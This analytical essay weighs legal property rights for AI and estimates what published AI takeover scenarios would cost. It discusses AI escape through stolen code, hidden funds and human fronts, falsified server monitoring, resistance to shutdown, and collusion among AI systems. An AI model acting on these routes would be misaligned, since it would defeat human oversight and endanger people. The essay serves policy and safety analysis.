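Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If an AI running on one chip can do a person's work at the same speed, and the chip rents for $3 an hour, nobody will pay the person much more than $3 an hour plus the cost of any robot the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein expect chip time to become so valuable that human wages could be high. But an AI with property rights would have a strong incentive to pay for more chip factories, and the additional chips would push wages back down.

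The model also favours trade because the payoff from an attack is fixed at 5,000, while the gains from trade keep growing. But an AI that seized the world's computers could also keep profiting from them. Trade is better for the AI only if people's work is worth more to it than the resources it could take from them, minus the losses and risks of a war.

Even a lasting peace could leave humans with little. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and an AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so each would accept a deal that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 percent, it could expect 72 percent from a war and humans only 8 percent. The AI would then reject any deal that left humans with more than 28 percent.

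Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make things worse if an AI used its money to become so strong that it neither needed to trade with humans nor feared a war with them. The rights would then have delayed a conflict from a time when humans might have won to a time when they were certain to lose. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might have to keep records of how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of itself. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

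An AI that legally owned property could at least pay a fine. But the ban on AI systems buying weapons or influence would have to cover purchases through human fronts, who may be inexpensive to hire. North Korea's known helpers cost it only about 4 percent of the money they handled.

### The case against AI rights

Hoel and Aguirre conclude that almost any rights for AI would lead to more, until AI systems had disempowered people. Hoel argues that rights inherently mean a loss of human control, because their purpose is to free the holder from control by others. AI systems are also easier to sympathise with than companies, and can argue for their own rights. If they got the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

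Hoel and Aguirre also deny that AI systems deserve human-like rights. They think today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness the networks had would be the wrong kind for personhood. They recommend building AI from networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that people could deny it rights in good conscience. These arguments do not answer Salib and Goldstein, whose model applies equally to an AI that feels nothing.

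The main disagreement is about whether humans can stay in control. Hoel and Aguirre want to require human control over every AI system. Salib and Goldstein agree that a ban on building dangerous misaligned systems might be wise if it were feasible, but they doubt that it is. Their proposal is for a world in which such systems already exist.

Brakel, writing for the Future of Life Institute, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that companies without humans could become the most successful in the world, and could lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel expects AI systems with free speech rights to go to court against even modest safeguards, such as a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems access to the courts, but they don't propose free speech rights.

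The opinion column *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (QOSHE, 2025) argues that an AI quietly accumulating property and contracts is a greater danger than an AI escaping. This worry is well founded, because the main obstacle to an AI-run company building wealth for the AI's benefit is its human owner, and property rights would remove that obstacle.

Suppose AI systems started with $1 billion and increased it by 30 percent a year, while the world's $500 trillion of household wealth grew by 5 percent a year. The AI systems would catch up after about 61 years, or about 20 if they doubled their money every year. People might be richer than today, but AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. This would count as a success in Salib and Goldstein's model because nobody would have attacked anyone, but the result could be much the same as gradual disempowerment.

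Keeping AI systems as property also concentrates wealth in the companies that own them. In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) present rights for AI agents partly as a check on those companies' power. They also respond to the objection that legal duties alone would be enough. Salib and Goldstein answer the same objection by arguing that duties cannot deter an AI that has nothing to lose.

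### Ships, reputations and pauses

Some proposals would give AI systems a limited legal standing without full property rights. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately as needed. For an AI with no owner, they draw on maritime law, under which a court can treat a ship as the defendant. An unpaid fuel supplier can have the ship arrested in port without first finding out who owns it. If nobody pays or provides security, the court can sell the ship to cover the debt.

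This would let a subscriber cheated by Fagan's ownerless newsletter sue the program and collect from its wallet. Fagan's own rules would instead give the program's savings to its creator or captor. But a ship has to enter a port eventually, while a program can move its money or copy itself to another country in seconds. A court could force payment only if it controlled the servers or the wallet's key, or if a stablecoin issuer helped.

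Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, looks at reputation instead. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), an agent with a good record has something to lose by misbehaving, and it may accept a temporary pause if it can keep the record and resume work afterwards.

Suppose an agent's future work is worth 100 to it, or 95 after a pause. If it resists the pause, it has a 40 percent chance of carrying on as before and otherwise loses everything, so resistance is worth 40. It should accept the pause only if it thinks its chance of being restarted is above 42 percent, since 42 percent of 95 is about 40. Kaal finds that an indefinite pause weakens the incentive to comply and can reverse it, and that a high risk of wrongful destruction can remove it. The incentive therefore depends on who can stop somebody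 from wrongly destroying the agent's record.

Relying on reputation would require much less legal change than granting property rights, and an agent with a good record would not necessarily become rich. But reputation restrains an agent only while it needs people's trust, so it would not restrain one that expected to take over.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* reaches a compatible conclusion from American law. It argues that even if some future AI systems had a fundamental right to continue existing, the law would still allow a mandatory off-switch that suspended them and saved their state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Kaal's argument suggests that regular reviews of each suspension would matter for safety as well as fairness, because an AI that expected never to be switched on again would have more reason to resist.

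### What voters think

Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of American registered voters by Center Square and Noble Predictive Insights, in which 77 percent said humans should always control AI as a tool and 11 percent said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel opposes AI personhood and had a reason to pick a favourable poll, but a somewhat different sample would be unlikely to reverse such a large margin.

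These answers don't show what voters think of the narrower proposal, because they cover all rights and personhood together. Someone who would never let an AI vote might let it own a bank account. Still, the result is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because even if a legislature passed it, an AI that followed the polls would have reason to expect a later legislature to repeal it.

### How the barrier affects cooperation

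Denying property to an AI that people can reliably control limits what it can buy and does little to reduce safety, because the AI could not win a fight anyway. But once an AI is strong enough to have a realistic chance of escape, the law that keeps it from getting rich also leaves it with nothing to lose, and lawmakers could not easily achieve the first effect without the second.

The worst arrangement may be a barrier that an AI can get around. An AI that keeps bitcoin in self-custody, or has a human front hold its money, has resources that it cannot go to court to protect. It would lose them if the authorities found them, however well it had behaved, so it would have a reason to hide from the authorities rather than cooperate with them. Such an AI would have much of the power that worries Hoel and Aguirre, but little of the incentive to keep the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope to give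 AIs.

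## What published takeover scenarios would cost

Keeping AI systems poor would prevent a takeover only if a takeover requires a lot of money. Published scenarios seldom include a budget, but three well-known ones are detailed enough to work out who would pay for what.

In a 2022 essay in Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to defeat humanity, and asks whether they could. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through several generations of models, and in the worse of its two endings the models take over by 2030. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from a fictional company called Galvanic. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the plot.

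| Scenario | What the AI must pay for | What it gets free | What money cannot buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Servers and property safe from shutdown | Hundreds of millions of copies, run on the hardware that trained it | Cooperation from the AI systems that people rely on for help |
| *AI 2027* | Almost nothing | Computing power, military access, factories and trillions of dollars of investment | Officials' trust, and a deal with China's leading AI |
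| Sable | 2,000 processors, helpers, bribes and laboratory work | An overnight run on 200,000 processors, and copies on customers' networks | Entry to military AI laboratories that have no internet connection |

### Who pays in each scenario

Karnofsky expects companies to create huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable. If these systems turned against people, they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where nobody could switch them off. Human allies could buy one for them. The systems could also get one for free by falsifying what a company sees, so that its servers appeared to be working for the company while serving as the headquarters.

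Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run few AI systems. A single AI would then have to break into some servers, recruit a few allies and earn money to rent more servers. This version depends most on money, so identity checks and freezes would hinder it most, although he notes that customers can usually rent servers without appearing in person.

In *AI 2027*, a misaligned model called Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because its developer, OpenBrain, gives it more responsibility as long as it seems obedient. Its successor, Agent-5, advises senior officials and persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The government then creates special economic zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones, which make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Agent-5 gets these resources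 by doing useful work and giving useful advice.

The sums at the start of that story are realistic. In 2026, OpenBrain has $35 billion of revenue and runs computing equipment that is worth $200 billion and draws 6 gigawatts. At the $20–47 billion per gigawatt that Benedict Evans gives for OpenAI's data centres, 6 gigawatts would cost $120–280 billion. Anthropic's revenue is already running well above OpenBrain's. It is much less certain that a government would trust one AI system with its weapons and factories.

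Galvanic tests its AI, Sable, by running it overnight on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours, according to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version. Sable uses the run to plan its escape. At a late-2026 rental price of $2.95 per processor-hour, the run would cost Galvanic about $9.4 million.

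After customers install Sable, it steals its own code and gains the use of 2,000 processors through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. It also does paid remote work by posing as human freelancers, using generated video in job interviews. North Korean programmers get similar work under borrowed names. A human intermediary keeps robots for Sable in a barn. Later, in the largest transfer, people voluntarily devote every AI processor in the world to running a smaller version of Sable, because they need it to design treatments during a pandemic it caused.

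Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website (*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*) that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. Galvanic, Sable's developer, could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and Sable might have become superintelligent at once. Galvanic would then have paid for everything, and Sable's own budget would have been close to zero.

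### Influence over people

Influence would cost these AI systems less than anything else they need. A hundred helpers paid as much as Christina Chapman, the Arizona laptop farmer, would cost about $6 million a year. An AI that befriended lonely people or promised them good treatment after a takeover, as Sable and the AI systems Karnofsky describes do, might pay less.

Politics costs more. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $15 billion on the American federal elections of 2024, so $100 million would be less than 1 percent of the total. But the same sum can make a donor important on a single issue. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund, spent about $130 million on those elections, and Congress passed the industry-backed GENIUS Act the following year. The industry also had other allies in Washington, so the fund's spending doesn't fully explain the law's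 passage. An AI would need citizens to make such donations for it, and in many cases their names would appear on a public register.

Money is an unreliable way to win votes. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his 2020 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination and won only American Samoa. In "AI 2027", the AI system Agent-5 gains influence because officials find its advice valuable. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

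Influence over the right people can occasionally give someone control of a country. In April 1953 the director of the CIA approved $1 million, about $12 million in today's prices, to bring down Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. He fell that August. Some of the officers commanding Iran's army changed sides, so the plotters did not have to build their own. But the CIA also had help from Britain and the shah, and a coup in one country is far from control over humanity. An AI could copy the method only where it had similar access to people in power.

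### Independent computing power

To be safe from its developer, an AI needs processors that the developer cannot switch off. Computing time is usually priced per hour on one H100, an AI processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At $2.50 an hour, one H100 costs $21,900 for a year of 8,760 hours, so $1 billion buys about 46,000 processor-years.

Real prices in late 2026 were mostly higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for an H100 on 28 November and $10.85 for the much newer B300. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that sellers advertised the H100 at a median of $3.53 in mid-October, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives Amazon's listed price for reserved H100s as $5.97.

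| Price per hour | Processor-years for $1 billion | Sable's 2,000 processors for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (round figure) | 46,000 | $44 million |
| $2.74 (H100, transactions) | 41,700 | $48 million |
| $2.95 (H100, late November) | 38,700 | $52 million |
| $5.97 (H100, Amazon) | 19,100 | $105 million |
| $10.85 (B300, late November) | 10,500 | $190 million |

The B300 is a better bargain than it looks because newer processors do more work per hour. A customer with no contract or credit history would probably pay closer to the advertised price than to the transaction price.

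A successful thief could therefore afford Sable's computers. Truth Terminal's coins peaked at a paper value of $43 million, which would have covered ten months of rent if anyone could have sold them at that value. With cooling and other equipment, 2,000 H100s draw roughly 3 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary business's power use. Running 38,700 H100s would take more than 50 megawatts and a large data centre.

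The processors also have to be available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that capacity for rent without a long contract had sold out in early 2026, and that customers who had some refused to give it up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An AI with $1 billion could have bought about 67,000 processor-years in October but only 49,000 in March, more than a quarter fewer. It might do better to use somebody else's processors without paying, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency.

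This is why the free hardware in Karnofsky's scenario matters so much. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The training calculations would be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could use the computing power that trained the model to run about 300 million copies for a year.

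An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it can run four copies of the AI. Running 300 million copies would therefore take 75 million H100s, which would cost about $1.9 trillion a year to rent, if that many existed. No AI could save up that much from theft or freelance work, but in this scenario the developer has already paid for the machines.

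The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. OpenBrain's new data centres in *AI 2027* can train a model with 10²⁸ calculations, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. The same hardware could run about 3 million copies for a year. Renting it for that year would cost about $19 billion, still three times as much as the Binance attacker stole.

### An industrial or military base

A private budget would not be enough to pay for factories and weapons. A million robots a month, at an optimistic $20,000 each, would cost $240 billion a year, not counting the factories. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. An AI could not match that spending by stealing from exchanges, even if every month it stole the amount that Binance lost.

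The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion today, and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. More than 80 percent of the money went to the two sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory where the physicists designed the bombs, took about 4 percent, so the project would have cost almost as much if the physicists had worked for nothing.

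A robot economy could eventually pay for its own growth, but becoming large would take either many years or a large initial investment. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the economy in their special zones would double in about a year on its own, and faster because it can trade with people. If an AI's factories double in value every year, it needs eleven and a half years to go from $1 billion worth of factories to $3 trillion. If investors give it $1 trillion worth at the start, it needs about nineteen months. The investment therefore saves the AI about ten years, during which people might notice what it was doing or build a rival.

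A government could also provide the military base. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might make a deal with a government to defend a piece of territory. If armies already relied on AI by then, the systems might operate enough drones to defend it themselves. In both cases, taxpayers would have paid for the weapons.

### Why cheap destruction is not control

The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plotters spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the attacks of September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people and did many billions of dollars of damage. Al-Qaeda gained no lasting control over anything in the United States, and it lost its base in Afghanistan within months because the attacks united powerful enemies against it.

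Holding a country is far more expensive than damaging it. The United States spent more than $2 trillion on the war in Afghanistan over twenty years, and the Taliban still took the country back in 2021. UN monitors estimated the Taliban's yearly income at between $300 million and $1.6 billion. The Taliban won with far less money, but they had local recruits and could outwait a foreign army, and an AI would have to find a substitute for both.

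An AI also depends on things that an attack would wreck. Its processors need electricity, cooling and repairs, and eventually replacements from some of the most complicated factories in the world. If it killed most people before machines could do this work, it would probably shut itself down. In one scenario, Sable looks for a way to weaken human control while preserving the infrastructure it needs, and robots replace workers as they die. In another, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027 but considers it too risky, and its successor doesn't kill people until mid-2030, when robots run most of the economy.

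An AI could still use destructive power as a deterrent. Karnofsky imagines a headquarters dangerous enough that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. North Korea's poor government has protected itself this way for years. Deterrence would cost much less than ruling the world, and it would protect the AI from shutdown while it built whatever else a takeover required. But deterrence alone would not be a takeover, and the threat would have to remain credible while governments looked for a way around it.

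### Money or labour?

Karnofsky thinks a capable AI would need little money because its main asset is its own labour. He writes that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AI systems that recruit people, make money and develop weapons. The Sable story reflects the same view, with just 2,000 processors in Sable's budget.

Running AI copies could cost Sable far less than hiring people. If each of its processors runs four copies, 8,000 copies work around the clock. A human employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so the copies do the work of about 39,000 people. At $100,000 each, those people would cost $3.9 billion a year, 75 times Sable's $52 million rent. Karnofsky's assumption about the computing power each copy needs is optimistic, since the report he relies on has a central estimate ten times higher. Even at that estimate, Sable's labour would cost less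 than a seventh of the human payroll.

Skilled people with little money have also succeeded before where a well-funded project failed. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department to build an aeroplane, which crashed into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew one that had cost them less than $1,000. An AI with a lot of labour but little money is suited to problems like this, which a few people can solve with good ideas and cheap materials. Breaking into a computer and persuading someone in conversation are often such problems.

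Understanding AI's reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reaches the opposite conclusion, that money and material resources are a binding limit. Grace's argument about people's place in society also supports this conclusion, and the Manhattan Project's budget is good evidence for it.

*AI 2027* contains another example, although it considers a takeover likely to succeed in a world like the one it describes. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, which matches the thinking of 15 million researchers. The copies speed up research on AI algorithms by a factor of only about 50, because they share a limited number of processors for their experiments. Adding labour without equipment quickly becomes less productive, even in a field where most of the work happens on computers. The problem would be worse in building factories.

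*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a forum essay, casts doubt on the contrast between money and labour. It argues that AI makes capital a general substitute for labour, because a data centre can do employees' work, and that money will therefore achieve far more than it does now. On this view, anyone with enough processors can have an AI's labour. The four big technology companies plan $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than 12,000 times Sable's yearly rent. If their AI systems were loyal and as capable as Sable, the companies could search for Sable with thousands of times as many copies as it had.

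Karnofsky answers that the AI systems used for defence might not be loyal. His scenario assumes that AI systems around the world, including most of those people try to use for defence, coordinate against humanity. The $650 billion would then fund AI systems working against humans. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption when Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to support each other against humans, although their goals differ. Neither scenario shows that such coordination is likely, and Karnofsky openly sets that question aside, but his conclusion depends on the coordination far more than on any sum of money.

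Money therefore seems to be a serious limit for an AI that has escaped alone into a world of loyal and equally capable AI systems. It could pay for some processors and helpers, but it would have no labour advantage and would need luck or a much better idea than its opponents had. The same limit hardly applies to a misaligned AI that its developer trusts. Sable leaves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, unproved because a proof would attract too much attention. In the real world, AI helped to prove it in November 2026. A model capable of such work does not have to steal $52 million for processors if its developer is already running it on far more than that money would buy.
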